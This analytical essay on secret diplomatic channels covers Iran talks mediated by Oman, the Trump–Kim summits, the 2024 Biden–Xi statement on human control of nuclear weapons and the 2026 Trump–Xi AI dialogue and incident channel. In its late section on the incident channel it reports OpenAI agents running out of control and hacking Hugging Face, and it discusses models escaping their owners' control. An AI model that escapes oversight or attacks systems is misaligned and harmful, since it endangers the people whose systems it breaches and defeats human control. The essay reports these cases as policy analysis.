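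The Iran deal's legal form made it easy to leave, but a treaty would have given only modest protection. The Senate had approved the ABM and INF treaties by huge majorities, and presidents withdrew from them in 2002 and 2019 without asking it. Secrecy explains much of the Gulf anger and some of the French irritation, but less of the opposition in Congress, which had known of the channel since late 2013 and spent much of 2015 arguing about published terms. The deal's content mattered most, above all the decision to allow enrichment and the expiry dates. Secrecy affected that content indirectly. Khamenei had confined the talks to the nuclear programme from the beginning, and Israel and Saudi Arabia, the governments most worried about Iran's missiles and militias, were not there to object.

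### Oman and the wars of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration returned to Omani mediation in April 2025. Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, and Araghchi, by then foreign minister, sat in separate rooms in Muscat while Omani officials carried messages between them. The deadlock was again over enrichment. Sullivan thought Trump first wanted a deal he could call better than the JCPOA, without firm views on its terms, and later demanded that Iran enrich nothing on its own soil. Tehran refused. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next scheduled round, and American forces struck three nuclear sites later that month.

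The talks resumed in Muscat on 6 February 2026, shortly after the Iranian government had violently suppressed mass protests. Trump had threatened to act if the government used violence against the protesters, but Sullivan told NPR (2026) that Trump probably felt free to make a nuclear deal anyway. The following week, AP reported, a senior Iranian security official, Ali Larijani, visited Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, carrying what looked like a letter in a plastic sleeve.

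On 27 February Albusaidi described the terms on American television, an unusual step for a mediator. In CBS News' *Full Transcript* of the interview, he says Iran had agreed to "zero stockpiling". It would keep no enriched material that could make a bomb, would dilute what it already had and turn that into fuel, and would give inspectors full access. He argued that this made the enrichment dispute less important, because a country that cannot accumulate the material cannot build a weapon from it. He said negotiators could agree on the broad terms "tomorrow" and carry them out within three months. Technical talks were due in Vienna the following Monday.

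The United States and Israel attacked the next day and killed Khamenei. Albusaidi's proposal was an ingenious way around a question on which neither leader would give in. But he was reporting what he believed Iran would accept, and no Iranian had signed a text saying so. Trump had also said that Friday that he was not happy with the talks. In 2013 the Americans had heard Iran's position directly from Iranian negotiators and written it down with them, so they had less to take on trust.

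Oman then lost its place as the main go-between. Iran fired drones at Omani ports, and Pakistan arranged a ceasefire in April. Trump left out Oman when he announced a deal that he said the Gulf states had approved, and Al-Monitor's *'Duplicitous' or neutral?* (2026) called Oman a "former mediator". Trump and Iran's president signed a memorandum to end the war in June. Fighting resumed in July after Iran attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which runs between Iran and Oman. By August Oman was negotiating with Iran over the strait for itself, and Trump was warning the Omani government about it, according to The National's *Iran and Oman near Strait of Hormuz deal* (2026).

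Washington also had to find out who could speak for Iran. According to L'Orient Today, the administration opened a secret line in May to the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, through the president of Iraqi Kurdistan. The administration wanted to check whether Araghchi and his fellow negotiator, the parliamentary speaker, really represented the Guards. The Americans had faced a similar problem in 1991, when Soviet diplomats could not make commitments on behalf of the General Staff.

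American and Iranian officials held their first shuttle talks in months in September, raising hopes of progress (Reuters, *Hope for progress after US, Iran hold first shuttle talks in months*, 2026). A senior Iranian official said nuclear talks could start only after Washington had met Tehran's conditions for reopening the strait (Hafezi, *Iran-US deal still out of reach despite heightened diplomatic efforts*, 2026). Qatar has since given both sides a draft interim deal. According to Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), Washington would lift its naval blockade and unfreeze some Iranian assets, while Iran would admit inspectors to the bombed nuclear sites. Iran would then reopen the strait under its agreement with Oman, which Washington objects to, and nuclear negotiations would follow.

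On 3 December Vice President JD Vance met Qatari and Emirati officials to make sure they were giving Iran the same message. Ravid (2026) reports in *Scoop* that the Qataris talk mostly to Iran's civilian leaders and the Emiratis to the Guards, and that Pakistan is still offering to mediate. No direct talks are planned. Iran wants Washington to lift sanctions and end the blockade before any meeting, and the Americans say they will not make concessions to get one. Iran's reluctance is easy to understand, because it had been attacked twice in nine months when another round of talks was already scheduled.

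### Singapore, June 2018

North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles and its largest nuclear device in 2017. The following March, South Korean envoys brought Trump an invitation from Kim Jong Un, and he accepted it immediately. The two governments had about three months to prepare. Mike Pompeo met Kim Jong Un in Pyongyang, first as CIA director and then as secretary of state. The diplomats Sung Kim and Choe Son Hui were still working on a statement in Singapore the day before the leaders met there on 12 June.

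The statement had four points. The two countries would establish new relations and try to build a lasting peace, North Korea would "work towards complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", and both would recover the remains of soldiers from the Korean War. The statement did not define denuclearisation, set a date, list facilities or provide for inspections. American officials had said beforehand that they wanted denuclearisation to be verifiable and irreversible, but neither word appeared, and when asked about this, Trump said there had been no time.

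To Washington, denuclearisation meant that North Korea would give up its weapons and the means to make them. Pyongyang pointed to the words "Korean Peninsula", and a commentary in its state media that December said the phrase included removing the American nuclear threat to Korea, which had to come first. On that reading, Washington would have to change how it protected South Korea and perhaps Japan. Pyongyang could also use the order of the four points to argue that better relations and a peace settlement should come before disarmament. In 1971 Washington and Moscow had disagreed over when to discuss the freeze on missiles, but both understood which missiles they were discussing.

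The Singapore summit changed some things. Trump announced that he would suspend large military exercises with South Korea, which surprised Seoul and the Pentagon. North Korea returned 55 boxes of remains that summer. Kim also continued to suspend nuclear and long-range missile tests, though he had declared that halt in April, before the summit. When Pompeo went to Pyongyang in July to ask for details, North Korea's Foreign Ministry called his demands "gangster-like".

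### Hanoi, February 2019

Trump and Kim met again in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February 2019. This time they made specific proposals.

| | Kim's proposal | What Trump asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | Dismantle all plutonium and uranium production at the Yongbyon complex, with American experts present | Dismantle every nuclear facility, including undeclared ones |
| Weapons | Not included | Hand over nuclear weapons and material; give up ballistic missiles and chemical and biological weapons |
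| Tests | A written promise to end nuclear and long-range missile tests | A halt to tests and to all other nuclear activity |
| Sanctions | Lift the civilian parts of five of the eleven UN resolutions | Keep them until North Korea disarmed, with economic help to follow |

The two sides later argued about how much Kim had asked for. Trump said the North Koreans wanted all the sanctions lifted. Ri Yong Ho, their foreign minister, said at a press conference that night that they had asked for only some to be lifted. Both had a case, because the request covered fewer than half of the resolutions, but those were the ones from 2016 and 2017 that did nearly all the economic damage by restricting coal, textiles, seafood and oil. It was also unclear at first what Kim meant by Yongbyon, a complex with hundreds of buildings, and American officials believed that North Korea was enriching uranium elsewhere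 too.

John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, writes in *The Room Where It Happened* (2020) that Trump pressed Kim to add something to his offer, such as his long-range missiles, or to accept a partial reduction in sanctions. Kim refused. They cancelled lunch and the signing ceremony, and Trump flew home, to Bolton's relief. Siegfried Hecker, an American physicist who had visited Yongbyon several times, argued in *Hinge Points* (2023) that Trump had missed a real opportunity, since Yongbyon was North Korea's only source of plutonium.

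Hecker's case is reasonable if Kim would have accepted less sanctions relief. The Iranian interim deal had exchanged limited steps for small instalments of relief that Washington could stop. Kim wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions that China or Russia could later have prevented it from restoring. There may have been a bargain between the two proposals, such as trading named buildings at Yongbyon for a temporary quota of coal exports. Working that out takes weeks and considerable technical knowledge, and two leaders could hardly do it in a morning.

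### Why nobody had prepared a text

Trump's envoy, Stephen Biegun, took office in August 2018 but had no regular counterpart until January 2019, when North Korea appointed Kim Hyok Chol. The two held talks for about three weeks, first in Pyongyang and then in Hanoi. They made progress on opening liaison offices and declaring an end to the Korean War, but Kim Hyok Chol had no authority to discuss nuclear weapons, which he said were a matter for the leaders. Biegun publicly admitted in January that the two governments had not agreed on a definition of denuclearisation.

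Kim Jong Un had good reasons to reserve discussion of the nuclear arsenal for himself. No North Korean official could safely suggest giving up part of it, and Trump had shown in Singapore that he would concede more than his advisers wanted. It therefore made sense to hold back until the summit, as it had for Soviet negotiators in 1972. Trump also encouraged this by praising his personal relationship with Kim and leaving the details for later. Each leader seems to have arrived in Hanoi expecting the other to give way, without knowing how far apart they were.

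Iran's negotiators also began in 2012 without enough authority, but Khamenei and Obama later delegated it, so Burns and Araghchi could spend days arguing about enrichment and go home without a public failure. Better preparation might still not have produced a deal with North Korea. Unlike Iran, which had no nuclear weapons to surrender, North Korea already had dozens, or the material for them. Kim also had no obvious reason to trust an American promise a year after Trump had left the JCPOA.

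Trump and Kim met briefly once more, at the border between the two Koreas in June 2019, and agreed to restart working-level talks. Those took place in Stockholm that October and lasted one day. North Korea resumed testing intercontinental missiles in 2022.

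## The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Jake Sullivan, who had opened the secret talks with Iran in 2012, became Joe Biden's national security adviser in January 2021. From 2023 he also had a private channel to Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on one sentence saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says it took more than a year to negotiate, and Beijing had rejected similar proposals twice earlier in 2024.

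### The Sullivan–Wang channel

American national security advisers had often kept a quiet channel to Beijing since Kissinger's secret trip in 1971, but the practice lapsed during Trump's first term. Drawing on interviews with 33 former Biden officials, Chivvis and Hsia (2026) describe in *Implementing the Biden Administration’s China Strategy* how the White House revived it. Xi provisionally agreed to a channel when he met Biden in Bali in 2022. Beijing then suspended contacts in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon. The White House renewed the effort through Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington. Officials spent months negotiating the agenda, how to keep the meetings quiet and what to announce afterwards.

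Sullivan and Wang first met in Vienna in May 2023 and talked for perhaps fifteen hours over two days. They met again in Malta, Washington, Bangkok and finally Beijing, in August 2024. Most meetings had one session on bilateral relations, one on world affairs and one on Taiwan. Sullivan kept only one or two aides in the room for the Taiwan session.

The channel between Sullivan and Wang was much less secret than Kissinger's with Dobrynin. The two governments announced the meetings afterwards, and American departments helped decide beforehand which messages Sullivan should carry. Wang became foreign minister again during 2023, so he was also running China's official diplomacy. The channel's main use was to prepare agreements for the presidents. Former American officials told Chivvis and Hsia that a request addressed to Xi could get other ministries to act when the Chinese foreign ministry could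 not.

### Woodside

Biden and Xi met for more than four hours at an estate in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Xi agreed to restore military contacts and to act against Chinese companies selling fentanyl ingredients. In exchange for help on fentanyl, Washington lifted sanctions on a Chinese police forensic institute, because American negotiators thought their Chinese counterparts had to show their superiors that China had received something.

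The presidents also agreed that their officials would discuss the risks of advanced AI. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House China official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave the subject the "cold shoulder". Neither Biden's remarks nor the American readout linked AI to nuclear weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

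The United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials wanted China and Russia to make a similar promise. But according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the United States included this commitment in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 and dropped it from the November version.

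### Seven hours in Geneva

The AI talks took place in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. About nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, according to The Japan Times (2024). American officials had told reporters not to expect any "particular deliverables", as NY1's *U.S., China to hold meeting on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported.

The Americans had privately hoped for more, and four people who were there described their disappointment to the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as an academic matter and soon turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese leaders took AI risk seriously in principle but felt much less urgency than Washington did. They expected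 China to use AI mainly in industry, so warnings about systems escaping human control seemed remote to them.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The official lists suggest that the contrast was less clear. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator among the Chinese delegation.

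The delegations' instructions probably mattered more than their expertise, because neither side had permission to offer what the other wanted. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation with Seth Center of the State Department, said in June that the talks were not a place to negotiate over technology restrictions. According to the Chinese readout, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the Chinese delegation protested those restrictions and called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance.

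According to The Washington Times (2024), Chhabra also said that the United States wanted every country to keep autonomous systems out of nuclear launch decisions and that China had rejected such limits in Geneva.

### China suspends the nuclear talks

Separate talks on nuclear weapons were going even worse. When they opened in November 2023, American officials proposed a crisis hotline, advance notice of missile launches and steps to avoid dangerous incidents in space. Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, report that six months later China had neither given a substantive answer nor agreed to meet again.

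On 17 July 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that Beijing would "hold off" on another round of nuclear talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. In June alone, Washington had announced sales of $300 million in fighter parts and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions (Liang, 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*).

Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, doubts that Taiwan was the only reason for the suspension. Lin had also complained more generally about American behaviour, and Chinese experts had come away discouraged from unofficial talks in Shanghai that spring, with one saying he had "lost heart". Kulacki thinks their reports to senior officials probably influenced the decision.

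The private channel continued after China's linkage stopped the nuclear delegations. Sullivan went to Beijing in late August and met both Wang and Xi. Two weeks later, about 60 of the 100 countries at a conference in Seoul endorsed a non-binding plan for military AI that included human control over nuclear weapons. China did not sign it, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*.

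### Chinese suspicion and Russian objections

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, names two obstacles to agreement. The first was Chinese officials' distrust of American proposals for reducing risk. He told the Los Angeles Times that they saw any American plan to limit a capability as "a trap". Because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, it has long had reason to keep its forces and procedures obscure. Chinese officials might have thought that a promise about launch decisions would invite questions about how their command system worked.

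The other obstacle was Russia, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Sullivan writes that China would open "daylight" between itself and Russia if it accepted such language in talks with Washington. He does not say why Moscow objected. One possible reason is Perimeter, a Soviet system, reportedly still in use, that can launch missiles automatically if the country's leaders are dead. China had endorsed a general nuclear principle before, but it did so alongside Russia, in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), which declared that nobody could win a nuclear war.

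Gewirtz says that Beijing agreed because other countries expected the two largest powers to lead on AI, and because agreeing had little downside. The American wording had also become easier to accept, since the sentence for Lima did not mention "informing and executing" a decision and so committed China to less than the Western pledge would have. Sullivan has an interest in stressing how hard the negotiation was, but China's refusals in Geneva and Seoul support his account.

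### The sentence in English and Chinese

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, about nine weeks before Biden left office. According to the White House readout published that day, both men endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Han and Yang, writing for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported the corresponding Chinese text as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定.

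The Chinese sentence most naturally translates as saying that humans "should continue to control the decision to use nuclear weapons". Its grammar would also allow "should maintain the decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons", but the Chinese foreign ministry's English version rules out that reading. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the ministry's version beside the American one, and the two sentences are identical from "the need" onwards. The surrounding passages of the two readouts differ more.

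| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear decision | A sentence of its own | In Chinese, the last clause of a sentence on AI governance |
| AI risks | The leaders affirmed the need to address them and improve AI safety | Not mentioned |
| International cooperation on AI | Included | Included |
| Military AI | The leaders stressed careful and responsible development | Not mentioned |

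Sullivan later called this a "joint statement", but the two governments signed no document and only issued their own readouts. That did little to weaken the nuclear commitment, because both had plainly agreed on its wording. Washington would find it harder to hold Beijing to the promise of responsible military AI, which appears only in the American readout.

### What the sentence covers

The Lima sentence covers the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons but not the steps before and after it. Before the decision, satellites and radars detect a possible attack, computers and officers work out whether it is real, and advisers give the leader a set of options. If the leader orders a strike, others transmit the order and launch the missiles.

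An AI system could therefore mistake a false alarm for an attack, recommend a strike and choose the targets without breaking the agreement, as long as a person gave the order. That person might have only a few minutes to question the system's assessment. The Western pledge is broader because it also covers actions that inform or carry out the decision. Armed forces already use AI to support decisions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes systems that help with targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, and reports their use in Gaza and Ukraine.

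The sentence also doesn't define human control, so it leaves open whether approving a computer's recommendation is enough. It doesn't apply to conventional weapons.

Neither side can check whether the other is complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but to verify this promise they would have to examine the software in each country's nuclear command system, which is among its most closely guarded secrets. Even if they could, engineers might change the software after the inspection.

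The agreement has no legal force either. No legislature voted on it, and each government can abandon it without notice. A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out. "No, obviously not," he replied, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Chivvis and Hsia therefore overstate the result when they write that the leaders agreed never to let AI seize control of launch decisions. Biden and Xi affirmed a principle but made no promise about what future governments will do.

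### An empty promise or a first step?

Before the Geneva talks, Paul Scharre, a specialist in military AI, called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). No government was known to be planning to let a computer make the decision to use them, and Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of it. The United States had already made a stronger promise in 2022. On this view, the statement did not require Biden or Xi to give up anything they had wanted.

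Sullivan defended the agreement as a precedent. He called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI while competing over it. He also thought it would be dangerous in the long term if two nuclear powers with advanced AI were unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field.

Both views are partly right. There is no evidence that the sentence changed either country's forces or plans, so it achieved almost nothing as a limit on weapons. But Chinese officials had refused the principle in Geneva, which they would have had little reason to do if it were as trivial to Beijing as it looked to Scharre. By accepting it, Xi also made a small diplomatic sacrifice, because Russia had resisted the same position.

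The precedent had little effect at first. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue but found them uninterested. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, the Geneva meeting was still the dialogue's only official one in May 2026. On nuclear weapons, *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026) found that the two countries still lacked ways to reduce the risk of war.

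### Did the leaders break the deadlock?

Biden and Xi did not work out the sentence in Lima. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* reported that the meeting lasted only 90 minutes and covered subjects from fentanyl to North Korea. A journalist said that officials had obviously negotiated the agreement beforehand and asked whether China had changed its position. Sullivan replied only that they "did not have this agreement at Woodside" and had it now.

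However, the officials had needed the leaders' help. The Geneva delegates had discussed the same principle six months earlier without agreeing, and the arms control delegates were no longer meeting. According to Gewirtz, Biden raised AI safety with Xi, and Sullivan discussed it with Wang. Only Xi could accept a position that China had publicly refused and that its closest partner opposed. The leaders' main contribution was therefore to authorise the agreement, and their meeting gave officials a deadline.

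It is less certain that the Sullivan–Wang channel produced the wording. Sullivan and Wang last met in August, and China declined to sign the Seoul plan in September. China may have objected only to the plan's broader language, or saved its agreement for Xi to give in person. Other officials may instead have settled the text in the autumn. Sullivan has not said where or when the Chinese position changed.

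## The Trump–Xi meetings and the AI dialogue, 2025–2026

The AI dialogue begun in Geneva lapsed when Donald Trump returned to office. But he and Xi Jinping met four times between October 2025 and November 2026, and AI became a regular subject. They agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious events involving AI systems. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also reported an understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions.

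### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi's meeting in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025 was mainly about trade. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) begins with Chinese commitments to stop the flow of fentanyl ingredients, lift export controls on rare earths and end retaliation against American chipmakers. No AI talks followed for almost a year. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the talks planned for September 2026 as the first under Trump. The Busan meeting helped the AI talks indirectly by calming the trade war. Bessent later said relations had been largely stable since that autumn, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

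Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first to China by an American president since 2017. Many disputes preceded it. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists sanctions on three Chinese firms whose satellite imagery had helped Iran strike American forces, and a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

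According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side would gain by striking first, but here the term referred to the whole relationship, including trade.

The leaders also discussed regulating AI and agreed to start talks between their governments, the Washington Examiner reported. In late July officials had still not set firm dates, but they planned to meet before Xi came to Washington on 24 September. Chinese and American specialists were cautiously hopeful. According to Fudan University (2026), the summit had helped make dialogue on AI more pragmatic. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford, examined the "uncertain promise" of the new channels.

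### Why Washington changed its mind

The Americans most likely changed their minds because they were alarmed by Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic released to selected organisations in the spring of 2026. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By May the newsletter Geopolitechs was asking in a headline whether Mythos was restarting the dialogue, and the Los Angeles Times, also in a headline, attributed the renewed contact to fear of an AI breakthrough.

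Such a model would make talks more attractive. If one American company could build it, Chinese companies would probably follow, and criminals could use a similar model once somebody published it for download. A victim might also blame a foreign government for an attack by a criminal's AI system, or by one that had escaped its owner's control. There is little evidence beyond timing that this reasoning moved Trump. But after meeting Chinese officials in September, Bessent said he wanted the two countries to reach a common understanding on runaway AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and on non-state groups, including those active in cyberspace.

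Washington also had a less cooperative motive. Asia Times (2026) predicted that intellectual property protection and the risks of advanced models would together top the September agenda, so Washington had apparently not dropped Kratsios's complaint about theft after the Beijing summit.

Chinese state media and commentators offered a more flattering explanation, that Trump wanted talks because he feared China was winning. They pointed to the AI partnerships Beijing formed with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. Those partnerships came too late to explain why Trump agreed in May to hold talks, but they may have made him keener.

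### Why the Treasury leads

Biden's White House and State Department ran the Geneva talks. Under Trump the Treasury has taken over, and Bessent deals with He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade negotiations. The two men were already meeting regularly about tariffs, so adding AI to their agenda was quicker than assembling new delegations. They discussed AI in New York on Sunday 20 September, during the trade talks that preceded Xi's visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". The Treasury also helps American banks defend against hackers, so Bessent has a professional interest in models like Mythos.

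Negotiators who also handle tariffs and farm purchases can bargain more widely than the delegates in Geneva could. But a trade dispute, such as one over soybeans, could also hold up a discussion of AI safety. Neither man commands armed forces, so other officials would have to carry out any rule on military AI. Bessent also doesn't control chip exports, which fall under Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department. Bessent had spoken publicly about differences between Treasury and Commerce over chip restrictions before playing them down in November.

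The channel between Bessent and He is much more open than the one Kissinger ran with Dobrynin. Both governments publicise the meetings, and Bessent discusses them on television. If the two governments also have a secret channel on AI, it has not become public.

### Two texts from Washington

Bessent and He agreed in New York to create a formal dialogue on AI and an emergency line for incidents. The Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Xi's state visit began three days later.

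The leaders talked at the White House on 24 September. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, and keep AI under human control. Trump reportedly answered that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

His public position was cooler. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity (ChinaTechNews, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026). In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

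The White House published its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government released its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) |
| Dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
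| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |

The two texts match so closely that both governments must have accepted the dialogue and the channel. Both texts refer to a "next" exchange, which implies that the governments counted the New York talks as the first. The dialogue was not entirely new, since the leaders had agreed in May to start talks and Bessent had announced a formal dialogue before Xi arrived.

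The US and Chinese armed forces agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its new working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. China's government called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

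### "Super intelligence"

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", according to IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but the Chinese government kept using "artificial intelligence" in its own text.

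On 29 September Trump signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order. American officials now use the two terms for the same thing, but most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A future negotiator could argue that an "SI incident" must involve an extremely advanced model, while an "AI incident" could involve any model. This does little harm while the two sides are only exchanging views, but a binding agreement would need a common definition. A one-word mismatch between the English and Russian texts had already caused trouble in May 1971.

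### What the incident channel still lacks

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone." Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

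An incident that Bessent discussed in September shows how hard the threshold is to set. OpenAI's AI agents had run out of control and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools that, like OpenAI, is based in the United States. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management and said that AI laboratories could slow their research down at any time. Washington would have had nothing to report under a rule that covered only attacks that harmed China, but it would also be reasonable to require an immediate warning to Beijing, since agents that had broken into one company's computers could break into others abroad.

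Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That would cover an agent that escaped from a laboratory. Such warnings are less suited to his other concern, non-state groups. If criminals in a third country attacked an American hospital with a model they had downloaded from a Chinese company, Beijing might not know about it, and Washington would probably find out first. The two governments have not explained whether the country attacked should use the channel to ask for help.

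Staffing affects whether a warning arrives in time. A message to a trade official's office on a Saturday night may not reach anyone who can disconnect a computer system or tell the armed forces that an attack was an accident. The receiving government would also have to decide whether to believe the message, because a state that had attacked deliberately could blame a runaway model. A government that reports a real accident also reveals something about its companies' technology and mistakes.

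The 1988 agreement on missile launch notification was easier to draft because a launch happens at a definite time and place, whereas an AI system might operate undetected for weeks before its developer noticed anything wrong.

Even so, Beijing's agreement to the channel was a real change. It had given Biden's officials no substantive answer for months when they proposed a nuclear hotline, but it agreed to this channel within days of the New York talks. On 10 November, though, Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

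### Bessent's speech and the chip restrictions

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

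Sharing test methods is a more practical aim than anything in the September texts. If officials on both sides knew how to check whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, they would at least have a common way to describe the danger. But the exchange would be awkward, because a good test of hacking ability also reveals what the tester knows about hacking.

Two days later a China Daily editorial (2026) welcomed dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions, further limiting China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. After the summit Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China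 could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few of them.

The timing might easily have wrecked the AI talks, as arms sales to Taiwan had halted the nuclear talks in 2024. But Xi went ahead with the meeting and called for more communication on AI safety. China had evidently not made the talks conditional on access to chips, at least in public. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute continued, though the two leaders held hands and briefly hugged at the summit.

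### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described it in three ways:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes"
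- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first version is much broader than the other two, which cover only major actions or operations. It would apply to a single drone choosing a target. Bessent did not define "major" or say what the human must do. A general who orders an offensive is involved in launching it, even if AI systems then choose every target without human approval.

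According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military decisions, and it presents human control as Xi's recommendation rather than something the leaders had agreed on. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's account but don't confirm it.

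In Lima, by contrast, both governments had published the same English sentence about nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would go further by also covering conventional operations. That would be a notable shift for Beijing, which refused to sign the Seoul plan on military AI in 2024, so a matching Chinese text would matter more here than for the rest of the summit. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

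In *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the news aggregator BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had reached a broader agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. This claim deserves little weight, because the Chinese readout mentions no such agreement and Bessent, in Reuters's report of his interview, mentions no guardrails beyond the military understanding.

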